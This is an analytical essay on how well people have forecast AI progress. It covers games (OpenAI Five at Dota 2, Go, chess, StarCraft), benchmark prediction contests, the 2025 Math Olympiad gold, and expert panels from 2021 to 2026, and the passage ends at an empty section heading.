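At The International, OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming in 52 minutes on 22 August and to a team of Chinese stars in 46 minutes the next day. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, told The Outline, in *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, that the team had put its chance of winning at 30 to 40 percent. He gave these figures after the defeat, but they fit the Team Secret result, and Berner and colleagues also recalled thinking that the program was probably not yet as good as the best players.

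The Outline described the event as a best-of-three series. If 35 percent was the chance of winning that series, it implies about a 40 percent chance of winning each game and a 36 percent chance of losing the first two. The result was therefore no great surprise by OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI's forecast scored between 0.09 and 0.16, compared with 0.25 for Irpan's. Irpan made his forecast two months earlier, without the Team Secret games to learn from.

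Irpan had underestimated how well the engineering would go. He had said the odds would improve if OpenAI could adapt its existing program instead of training a new one, and OpenAI did so with a technique it called "surgery." When its programmers added a new input or enlarged the network, they set the new connections so that the program at first played almost as before. The program still lost. Irpan's reasons had concerned training time and programming, and he had not estimated how much better a team at The International would be than the semi-professionals the program had just beaten.

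He had also expected a one-sided match, because a fast-improving program spends little time at the same level as its opponent. The games of 5 August fit that expectation well, but OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) described the two defeats as close, with the program keeping a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes.

Engadget's *AI isn't good enough to beat the best 'Dota 2' players* (2018) noted that the rules had changed between the two events, which makes the results hard to compare. A third party now chose the heroes, so the program could not use its skill at picking them. Each team also had a single courier that opponents could kill, instead of five invulnerable ones. The five couriers had constantly supplied the program's heroes with healing items, which let them keep attacking. The program had only six days to train with the single courier. OpenAI did not blame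 the courier for the defeats and thought the program needed more training, fewer bugs and less hand-written logic.

After one of the bots repeatedly wasted its hero's most powerful ability, Brockman told The Outline that many people were already concluding that bots would never learn to give up short-term gains for a later win. He thought one strange habit was poor evidence for this old belief about long games. He recalled a semi-professional who kept beating the one-against-one bot and blamed the bot's losses on its odd behaviour. A week later, the bot beat him while behaving the same way.

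### From ten private wins to the champions

OpenAI kept training the same program. In private matches, it won all three games against Team Lithium in October 2018, all four against SG Esports in January 2019 and all three against Alliance in February. Two of the games against SG Esports used identical heroes on both sides, but most of the ten games were played under rules close to those of the final match.

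OpenAI announced these results only when the program played OG, who had won The International in 2018. Until then, the latest results known to outsiders were the program's two defeats at The International. There is no known numerical forecast of the OG match from before it was played. Irpan wrote afterwards that he had thought OG would have a chance only if the rules were radically different from those of the previous August.

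The program beat OG 2–0 on 13 April 2019, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. OG were the reigning champions but not the strongest team at the time, and Irpan pointed out that GosuGamers ranked them eleventh. He did not think this mattered, because the earlier private wins made a fluke unlikely and more training would probably have been enough to beat stronger teams, though nobody tested the latter.

OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement since August to eight times as much training compute. By its count, the program had now played about 45,000 years of Dota, up from 10,000, and had used about 800 petaflop/s-days, which implies about 100 for the version that lost at The International. (One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 calculations a second for a day.) OpenAI had also doubled the size of the network's memory, so each year of play took more computation.

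A second training run suggests that compute was only part of the explanation. After the OG match, OpenAI trained a new program called Rerun from scratch, using the final rules and network and settings based on what it had learned. After only about 150 petaflop/s-days of training, Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. It had used about 1.5 times as much compute as the version that lost at The International, while the version that beat OG had used about eight times as much. The larger network and months of corrections must have contributed a good deal. Still, Rerun also used PPO without a hierarchy, and it needed no surgery, so surgery was not a new technique that OpenAI had to use in place of hierarchy.

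### OpenAI's surprise

OpenAI had chosen Dota because it seemed impossible with existing methods, and hoped that solving it would force the company to invent better ones. The company had expected to need "sophisticated algorithmic ideas, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning", but two days after the OG match it wrote that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale." It added that most of its research had gone into achieving that scale.

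OpenAI's statements from 2017 support its account that the victory was surprising, although a company that has just won a famous match has an interest in making it look that way. In 2017 it expected that it would have to push the limits of AI to play the full game. Some of the team changed their minds before the public did. By November 2017, Sidor already thought that scaling up existing algorithms was usually the quickest way to improve. The victory was therefore most surprising compared with what the team believed when the project began.

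The program also seems to have used its long horizon. Berner and colleagues took a skilled version whose half-life was about two minutes and continued its training with different discount factors. Versions with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest tested, whose half-lives were about four to eight minutes, though the gains shrank towards the end of that range. An algorithm that could not connect actions with distant rewards should have gained nothing from a longer horizon, or become worse.

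To look for plans inside the network, Raiman and colleagues trained small additional networks to predict from its memory which buildings its team would soon attack. These could often do so 30 to 90 seconds in advance. In the first game against OG, they predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. This is weaker evidence than the horizon test, because the memory might contain signs that an attack is likely without containing a plan. Ninety seconds is also far less than half an hour.

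The win over OG showed that a program can beat champions at a game this long without a built-in hierarchy, though a hierarchy might still be useful. Raiman and colleagues note that researchers developed hierarchical methods partly so that programs could learn from less experience, and OpenAI Five needed 45,000 years of it. The frequent rewards for gold, kills and towers also gave the program much of the guidance that intermediate goals would have provided. It is still unknown whether PPO could have reached the same level with a reward only for winning.

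### Forecasts that the matches left open

OpenAI Five never played with the full pool of 117 heroes, so a forecast that existing methods would fail at unrestricted Dota has not been tested. OpenAI expected more heroes to be manageable, since going from five to 18 had hardly slowed training. Berner and colleagues later found that a program learning 80 heroes improved only about 20 percent more slowly early in training than one learning 17, and suggested that it could reach a similar level with about 20 percent more training.

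In its one serious attempt to add heroes, OpenAI trained with up to 25 for several weeks, and its play with the new ones reached about the 95th percentile of players. That play was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the OG match. OpenAI did not have time to find out why. It suspected that the network might be too small, or that the new heroes needed much more practice because the program already played the others so well. Early progress may therefore be a poor basis for estimating how long it would take to train a program with all the heroes.

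Playing with all 117 heroes would also have required a new method for picking them. With 17 heroes there are about 4.9 million ways to form two teams of five, and OpenAI calculated the program's chance of winning with each. With 117 there are about 2 × 10^16. Irpan thought a program could learn to choose from the full set, but that the need to learn this and the cost of training made another attempt unlikely.

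He also fully expected somebody to find a trick that OpenAI Five could not handle in the public games that followed the OG match, as visitors to The International had with the one-against-one bot. Of the 3,193 teams that played it, 29 won at least once. This fits his forecast, but those teams may have won by playing well rather than by finding a trick.

OG's captain, N0tail, made a bolder claim after losing. He was sure that his team would win at least one of five more games, and believed that after 50 it would be winning very reliably. Two losses are weak evidence against the first part. Someone who began by treating every winning rate for OG as equally likely, and had seen only those two games, would give the team a 62.5 percent chance of winning at least one of the next five. Counting the program's ten private wins over other professional teams as OG losses lowers the figure to 28 percent.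 Neither figure accounts for OG learning the program's weaknesses, which N0tail's forecast depended on. Two days after the OG match, before the public games, OpenAI announced that it was retiring the program from competition, and Berner and colleagues list no rematch with OG.

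## The lessons drawn from the surprises, and the objections

The table below lists the main forecasts about Go, StarCraft and Dota 2 from before the match against OG. It includes one by David Levy, who had won two chess bets against computers. In early 2016, he admitted in HuffPost UK that for years he had not expected Go programs to reach world-champion level until about 2035. "Not scorable" marks forecasts with no date or probability, or with unpublished details.

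| Forecaster and year | Target | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, 1997 | Beat people at Go | 100 years, maybe more | 2016 | About 80 years too late | Beginners soon beat every program |
| Foresight Exchange, 1997 | Go champion before 2020 | 60% | Yes | Brier 0.16 | None recorded |
| Hans Berliner, 1997 | Best Go players (probably) | "Maybe in 20 years" | 2016 | 1 year too late | None |
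| Darren Cook's survey, 1997 | 1-dan Go program | Before 2011, by John Tromp's account | 2009–2012 | Not scorable | Unpublished |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, 2007 | Go champion by chess-style search | By 2017 | 2016, by other methods | Right date, wrong method | Faster chips, better pruning |
| Don Dailey, 2007 | Best Go players | A few decades | 2016 | Over 10 years too late | Probable need for a new technique |
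| David Levy, up to 2016 | Go champion | About 2035 | 2016 | 19 years too late | Experts cannot explain their judgment |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, 2011 | Best Go players | 2015 | 2016 | 1 year too early | Trend in program strength |
| Rémi Coulom, 2014 | Go win without a handicap | "Maybe ten years" | 2016 | 8 years too late | None |
| Nick Bostrom, 2014 | Go champion | About a decade | 2016 | 6 to 8 years too late | Gain of one dan a year |
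| Michael Bowling, 2015 | Superhuman Go | Five years at most | 2016 | None | None recorded |
| Metaculus, January 2016 | Beat a Go professional in 2016 | 32% | Yes | Brier 0.46 | Various |
| Lee Sedol, February 2016 | His match with AlphaGo | He wins 5–0 or 4–1 | He lost 1–4 | Brier 0.93 (implied) | AlphaGo's games in October |
| Good Judgment Open, March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee | 65% | Yes | Brier 0.12 | Various |
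| Machine learning researchers, 2016 | Best StarCraft II players, from video | 50% by 2022 | Not by 2023 | Slightly too early | None recorded |
| Byun Hyun Woo, 2017 | StarCraft professional | Not in his lifetime | December 2018 | Probably decades too late | Hidden information, surprises |
| Dave Churchill, 2017 | StarCraft professional | 5 to 10 years | December 2018 | 3 to 8 years too late | Weakness of existing bots |
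| Alex Irpan, 2017 | Full Dota 2 | Impossible with current methods | Restricted game won in 2019 | Not scorable | Poor long-term planning |
| OpenAI and others, before 2018 | Games as long as Dota 2 | Need new algorithms | PPO won the restricted game | Not scorable | Rewards come too late |
| Alex Irpan, June 2018 | OpenAI Five beats professionals at The International | 50% | No | Brier 0.25 | Steady progress, little time |
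| OpenAI, August 2018 | The same | 30–40% | No | Brier 0.09–0.16 | None recorded |

Nine of these forecasters predicted when a program would beat the best Go players. Five gave dates that were more than five years too late, and none gave a date more than a year too early. Perhaps those who were late failed to foresee large budgets, or took the failures of existing methods as proof that a new idea was needed, or trusted intuition when they could have extended a trend. Each explanation fits only some of the forecasts.

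### Small teams and large budgets

Levy said his Go forecast was wrong because he had not anticipated that Demis Hassabis, whom he called a "genius games player", would decide to work on Go. Coulom and Bostrom made a similar mistake. They based their forecasts on programs that one or two people had written, but DeepMind then put 15 to 20 people and hundreds of processors on the problem.

Forecasters who considered only the falling price of computing would have missed most of the increase in the computing power used for the largest AI experiments. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that the cost of these experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It bases this on computation growing about ninefold a year, while the price of computing took four to 12 years to fall by a factor of ten. With a constant budget, computation would have grown by a factor of only 1.2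 to 1.8 a year.

Anyone who learned from AlphaGo to expect bigger budgets also had to consider when the growth would stop, because spending cannot rise that fast for long. AI Impacts estimated that AlphaGo Zero, the largest experiment at the time, cost about $10 million. At the same growth rate, the largest experiment five years later would cost between $37 billion and $350 billion.

The size of the surprise also depended on when somebody decided to fund the work. Brundage thought AlphaGo's algorithms could not have produced a superhuman program on the hardware of ten or twenty years earlier. He suggested that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, the same algorithms might have gone straight from amateur to superhuman level on better hardware.

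Budgets do not explain every late forecast, though. DeepMind had already announced its work on StarCraft when Churchill forecast five to ten years. OpenAI knew how much it could spend and still expected to need new algorithms. Even if DeepMind brought Go forward by ten years, as Christiano estimated, that accounts for only an eighth of Hut's error.

### Waiting for a new idea

A different explanation fits the Dota 2 forecasts. Researchers had seen reinforcement learning do poorly on long games at a small scale, and concluded that it needed something like a hierarchy. Irpan had also expected the five networks to need some communication, such as receiving each other's actions at every step. OpenAI Five succeeded without a hierarchy or this kind of communication.

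Irpan noticed that scale was not the only reason for the bots' teamwork. Besides training them for longer, OpenAI made teamwork easier by giving each network data about its teammates, so it could work out what they had just done. The restricted rules also limit the lesson, because the full game might still need a hierarchy.

A chess programmer had made a similar mistake 25 years earlier. In *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, Whitley (1993) asked an internet newsgroup when a program would beat the world champion. Robert Hyatt of the University of Alabama at Birmingham replied that he had changed his estimate from 2000 to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent a couple of years on the problem of the isolated passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can protect. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, and his program could not search deeply enough to tell which.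 Hyatt thought programs already searched well enough and now needed better knowledge of chess.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov four years later. Hyatt was partly right about what it would take, since Hsu wrote in IEEE Spectrum that chess programs gained from a better scoring formula and more selective search as well as from deeper search. But Hyatt had failed to solve a problem for two years and wrongly expected it to hold up the whole field for two decades.

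Many Go forecasters made this mistake about time too. Dailey thought programs would probably need a new technique, and they did, but it arrived much sooner than he expected. Strong move-predicting networks came seven years after his forecast, and AlphaGo's value network came within another year.

Failure at a small scale is still some evidence that a method will fail at a larger one. Null-move pruning made a Go program weaker, and there was no sign that faster hardware would fix it. But whether a program improves with more computation is a better guide than how weak it is now. Clark and Storkey's networks improved this way in 2014. OpenAI Five was still improving in June 2018, which is why Irpan gave it a good chance despite his earlier doubts.

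### Trends against intuition

Brundage argued that nobody should have taken gut feelings about Go very seriously, because research had already shown that models forecast better than intuition. Levy's chess forecasts allow a small test of this, since he used both a model and intuition to predict when the same event would happen.

In 1986 Levy extrapolated from the performance ratings of chess programs between 1967 and 1985, and his graph reached world-champion level in 1994, three years too early. Whitley, who describes the graph, had read about it in a book Levy co-wrote. At the 1989 computer chess championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when programs would reach that level. Levy, who had evidently stopped trusting his graph, answered 2014, which was 17 years too late.

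But the graph did no better than the group as a whole. Whitley put the median answer at about 2000, three years too late. The mean was 2005, even without the people who answered "never". Seven people in Whitley's newsgroup discussion, including Hyatt, gave a year or said it would never happen. Their median was 2008, using the middle of Hyatt's range, but a few internet volunteers are a poor sample of chess experts.

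Kasparov, the world chess champion, also trusted his intuition. In January 1988 a reporter asked him whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied "No way," as Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recalled. The programs Hitech and Deep Thought beat two widely respected grandmasters in 1989, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Kasparov then told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that no computer would beat the best player before the end of the century. He trusted human ingenuity to keep people ahead of computers, much as Lee Sedol later trusted human intuition.

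Chess forecasters had less excuse for ignoring the trend than Go forecasters did. AI Impacts found that the ratings of the best chess programs rose very regularly from 1984 to 2018, whereas Go programs stalled after 2012. StarCraft and Dota 2 had no comparable series to extend. Bostrom had a trend, but his forecast was wrong because he gave a later date than the trend supported.

Chess is also evidence against the idea that a rich company always gets results sooner than the trend predicts. The grandmasters' defeats in 1989 attracted IBM, which paid for Deep Blue, but the machine beat Kasparov three years after the date on Levy's graph. Even 1997 may be a little too early a date for a program of champion strength. Levy (1997) compared the old guesses with extrapolations of search speed and playing strength, and concluded only that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players.

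### Irpan's ten points and Sutton's lesson

Irpan had been sceptical that only slow computers were holding AI back, and had credited hardware and software equally with what AI could do. In June 2018, OpenAI Five helped move him to "something like 60-40" in favour of hardware. He was also influenced by a recent reinforcement learning contest, whose winners had used tuned versions of standard algorithms, including PPO, and by a growing number of similar results.

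Ten points is a small change, but it concerns AI as a whole. He changed his mind much more about Dota 2. Ten months after writing that current approaches could not solve the game, he gave a program trained with plain PPO an even chance of beating professionals in matches with a limited set of heroes.

He also gave a practical reason why scale so often seems to work better. A researcher can spend years on hierarchical learning and perhaps never get beyond small problems, or can add more graphics processors, which "never hurts and likely helps". So people try scale more often. No one is known to have trained a hierarchical program with as much computation as OpenAI Five, so there is no fair comparison of the two approaches.

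Before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage said that a win for AlphaGo should make people more confident that deep reinforcement learning improves with scale, and that a loss should make them less confident. Progress on Atari games had already made him more confident. Programs had been near human level around 2014 and 2015, and by March 2016 their mean score was about six times the human one.

The best-known statement of the lesson is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), published a month before OpenAI Five played OG. Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, argued that general methods that use more computation win in the long run, "and by a large margin". His main examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, he wrote, researchers built in their own knowledge, which helped at first and then held them back. He thought they planned as if computing power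 were fixed, when far more would be available soon after a typical project ended.

This describes the Go programs of 1997 to 2007 well. It fits OpenAI Five less well, because its developers also built in some of their own knowledge of the game.

A reader in the online discussion *the bitter lesson an article about compute vs human* objected that Sutton was wrong about Go. On this view, Go programs improved because people had new ideas about what to compute. One advance was Monte Carlo programs, which spent so much time playing out simulated games that they searched smaller trees than their predecessors, and which combined the results of different lines of play differently. The other was large neural networks.

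The history of Go supports the objection that old algorithms needed more than faster machines, but Sutton did not claim otherwise. He named search and learning as the methods that benefit most from computation, and he credited self-play with teaching Go programs to judge positions. AlphaGo's new ideas were forms of search and learning.

The objection is more serious when the essay is used as a guide to forecasting. In 2007 Hsu's chess-style machine and MoGo both relied on search that could use more computation, so Sutton's principle would not have helped anyone choose between them. It also doesn't indicate when a game will be mastered. Sutton noted that Go followed the same pattern as chess but 20 years later, although Go programmers had access to faster computers throughout those years.

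### When the optimists were wrong

People usually cite Simon's 1957 forecast as a warning against expecting too much. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage from a talk that Simon wrote with Allen Newell, another founder of AI. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He also predicted that computers would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

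Simon had little evidence for his chess forecast. He mentioned a computer that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several that had been programmed with the basics of chess. He relied on the speed of research in general, and admitted that there were still very few successful programs of the kind he had in mind. His deadline passed in 1967, thirty years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. If only the eventual result matters, he was right about chess, but that standard ignores the forecast dates and would also make Hut right about Go.

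Other AI researchers repeated Simon's mistake and lost money on it. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, Levy's 1968 bet began when John McCarthy lost a friendly game to him and said a program would beat him within ten years. Seymour Papert of MIT and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California later joined McCarthy's side, which more than doubled the stake.

Levy recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* that no program was good enough to make a formal match worthwhile until 1977. He won the bet in Toronto in 1978 against Chess 4.7. Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989, so the researchers had been about eleven years too optimistic. But Levy also bet the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov a case of Scotch that computers would not master a particular rook ending, and he lost within about a year.

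Prominent experts were too optimistic about computer chess in 1957 and 1968, while others were too pessimistic between 1988 and 1993. In a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed old AI forecasts and found that most AI researchers had begun to guard against overoptimism by the early to mid-1970s. This may have made some later forecasters too cautious, but a few chess forecasts are not enough to show it. Applying a general rule that experts underestimate AI would have made Simon's 1957 forecast, which was already too optimistic, less accurate.

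### Which forecasts people remember

People who collect old forecasts tend to find the striking ones. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the forecasts in a collection of 65 about human-level AI came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. He suspected that the collectors had found the forecasts that were familiar in their own social networks. He also thought early sceptics might have had less reason than optimists to publish their views.

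Some famous forecasts may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found several accounts in which Minsky denied saying it, and clear factual errors elsewhere in the article.

The Go forecasts have the same problem, since people looked for them because AlphaGo had won sooner than many expected. If Go programs had stalled until 2030, Yamashita's forecast might now be the famous mistake, and Coulom's "maybe ten years" might be cited as an example of expert optimism. Levy's correct prediction that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994 gets little attention.

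People also remember their own forecasts selectively. In 2016 Levy wrote that his 1986 article on chess had predicted that a program would first beat a reigning champion in 1997. Whitley's account of Levy's graph gives 1994. The article may have contained both dates, but Levy did not mention that he had answered 2014 in the 1989 survey.

Surveys avoid most of this, because someone records all the answers before the result is known. The 1989 chess survey had a median error of about three years, on the late side, compared with eighty years for Hut and nineteen for Levy. The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers gave dates that were too early for most of the game-playing tasks whose 50 percent dates had passed by early 2023.

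## Whether later forecasters still expected too little

Forecasters after 2019 knew the results of the matches against Lee Sedol and OG. Many of them also gave full probability distributions, so we can tell how surprised they should have been as well as how far off they were. Their questions are mostly about language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text) and benchmarks (fixed sets of problems for comparing programs).

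### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt offered prizes for predicting the best score any program would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. His group had produced two of them, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark. Steinhardt reported the first year's results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

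| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9 percent. Forecasters expected it to rise by about six points in a year, but it rose by 43. They had predicted 52 percent for June 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high, but programs nearly reached that score three years early.

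The 50.3 percent result happened to come out on the day of the deadline, and a day's delay would have made the forecast for 2022 look much better. But the forecasts of 21 percent for 2023 and 31 percent for 2024 would still have been too low, because the best score to date never goes down.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40 percent chance that this limit alone had pushed the MMLU result outside his 90 percent range. He did not offer the same explanation for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no such limit. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

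A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that researchers had tested very few programs on MATH by 2021, so the low scores were weak evidence of how hard it was. On an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. Forecasters who had checked how scores usually change in a new benchmark's first year would have allowed for a much larger jump.

Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters. His evidence was thin, consisting of his own surprise and a remark by someone who had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond existing programs. He changed his mind a year later. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he compared several groups' forecasts for June 2023 and wrote that the experts "did pretty well". In the forecasts he had registered himself, the MATH result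 fell at the 41st percentile and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle.

At least one expert had therefore corrected his error after one bad year. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is harsher. It says that both experts and superforecasters systematically expected too little across the whole exercise from 2021 to 2023.

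### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students write proofs for six problems. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal standard. The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A Google system also won gold that month, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

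Three years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Gizmodo reported that the experts expected an AI to win gold in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. An AI did so in 2025, five years before the experts' date and ten years before the superforecasters'.

Christiano and Yudkowsky, who also disagreed over how sudden AlphaGo had been, gave odds on the same event. In November 2021 Christiano put the chance of gold in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025 at 8 percent, and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The tournament's probabilities in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

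| Forecaster | Chance of gold by July 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano, 2021 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Experts in the tournament, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | 16% | 0.71 |

Yudkowsky won, but he had also thought an AI gold unlikely, giving it a 16% chance to Christiano's 8%. Christiano had promised him one "bit" of credit for a win, which means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, because he gave the outcome twice the probability. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way, since neither of them had thought about the question for long.

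Yudkowsky and Christiano also had to settle what counted for the bet. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he wanted the bet to cover only an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to "yes", and a commenter on the bet reported that Christiano had confirmed it.

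Christiano had warned in advance that he would learn little about extending trends from a loss, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extend. He also noted that the field had attracted little investment, the same reason he gave for AlphaGo's sudden lead. Yet Wei wrote that OpenAI had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". The relevant investment had apparently gone into language models in general, so a forecaster who looked only at spending on theorem proving would have missed it.

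Some people who knew the contest better thought gold was much more likely. One commenter on the bet, who had won a silver medal and later served on the jury of a related competition, argued that existing equation solvers could handle most of the geometry problems. A program could then have a chance of gold by solving an easy combinatorics problem and one or two others, and he gave better than even odds that programs could solve such combinatorics problems by 2024. Another commenter guessed 30 percent on intuition alone. A third had just bet the play-money market down from 58 to 40 percent and thought he was getting a bargain. A price that one person can move by 18 points is poor evidence of what a crowd believed, but even a forecast of 40 percent would have scored 0.36, far better than anyone in the table.

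By early 2025, most forecasters no longer gave timelines of decades. On Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), the median forecast from 284 people was April 2026. That question requires a program with public code, so OpenAI's result could not resolve it.

The tournament's participants made smaller errors in the same direction on three language benchmarks. The experts had assigned a probability of 21 percent to the score that programs reached on MATH, 25 percent to the score on MMLU and 44 percent to the score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. The superforecasters had assigned 9, 7 and 20 percent.

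Superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group over all 38 questions whose answers are known so far, which also cover nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the rule did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

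### The panel of 2025 and 2026

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panelists could have read about the earlier errors. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they predicted the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030.

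OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33 percent, reaching the experts' figure for 2030 almost as soon as the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

That result rests on only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. At the time of the survey, no model had solved more than one, but together the models had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number solved by at least one model from three to five. The benchmark's organisers also keep changing the problem set, and the institute warned that later sets might produce lower scores.

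A model that solves 14 percent of such problems on average would get about two out of 15 right, and by luck would get five or more about one time in twenty. But the question was about the best score by any model on any set, which gave many chances for a lucky score. A careful forecaster would have raised the estimate to allow for that. The 14 percent forecast was too low for the question as written, though luck probably explains part of the 19-point gap.

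In the spring of 2026 the institute asked about the time horizons of AI models, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon here is the length of software task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured in hours of work for a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

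On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) noted that this already exceeded the public's forecast and came close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' forecast will be about right only if the record hardly rises again before the year ends.

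The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December 2026 means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert said 2030. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown after 2026 or many of them had not compared their two answers. The superforecasters, who had done worst on the Olympiad, said 2028, which is more consistent with their forecast for 2026.

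### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasters who predicted very fast progress have instead expected too much. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so that a year of predicted progress takes about a year and a half.

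The figure depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged within categories, such as benchmarks or revenue, and then across them. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. But seven of the 15 concern computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted and which the authors considered less informative.

Their worst benchmark forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a program can fix real faults in software. They expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. They also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, mainly because their estimate for early 2025 was too high. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, however, reached about $20 billion, above the $18 billion they had predicted.

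Progress on time horizons ran at 66 percent of the pace shown in the forecasters' published curve, but that curve contained a drawing error. Progress was 104 percent of the pace their model actually predicted for a scenario of this speed.

A survey of 421 people at the end of 2024 covered a broader sample of optimists. Half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists their median forecasts for the end of 2025. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3 model, announced around the time of the survey.

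| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
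| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were good, at least for the benchmarks. Two were almost exact, two were too low and only one was too high, even though the group expected a lot from AI. Epoch AI found that some forecasters who got Cybench wrong had judged it to be hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in computer security.

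The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the organisers' starting figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, when it actually grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given a forecast of only $19 billion.

### Whether the errors share a direction

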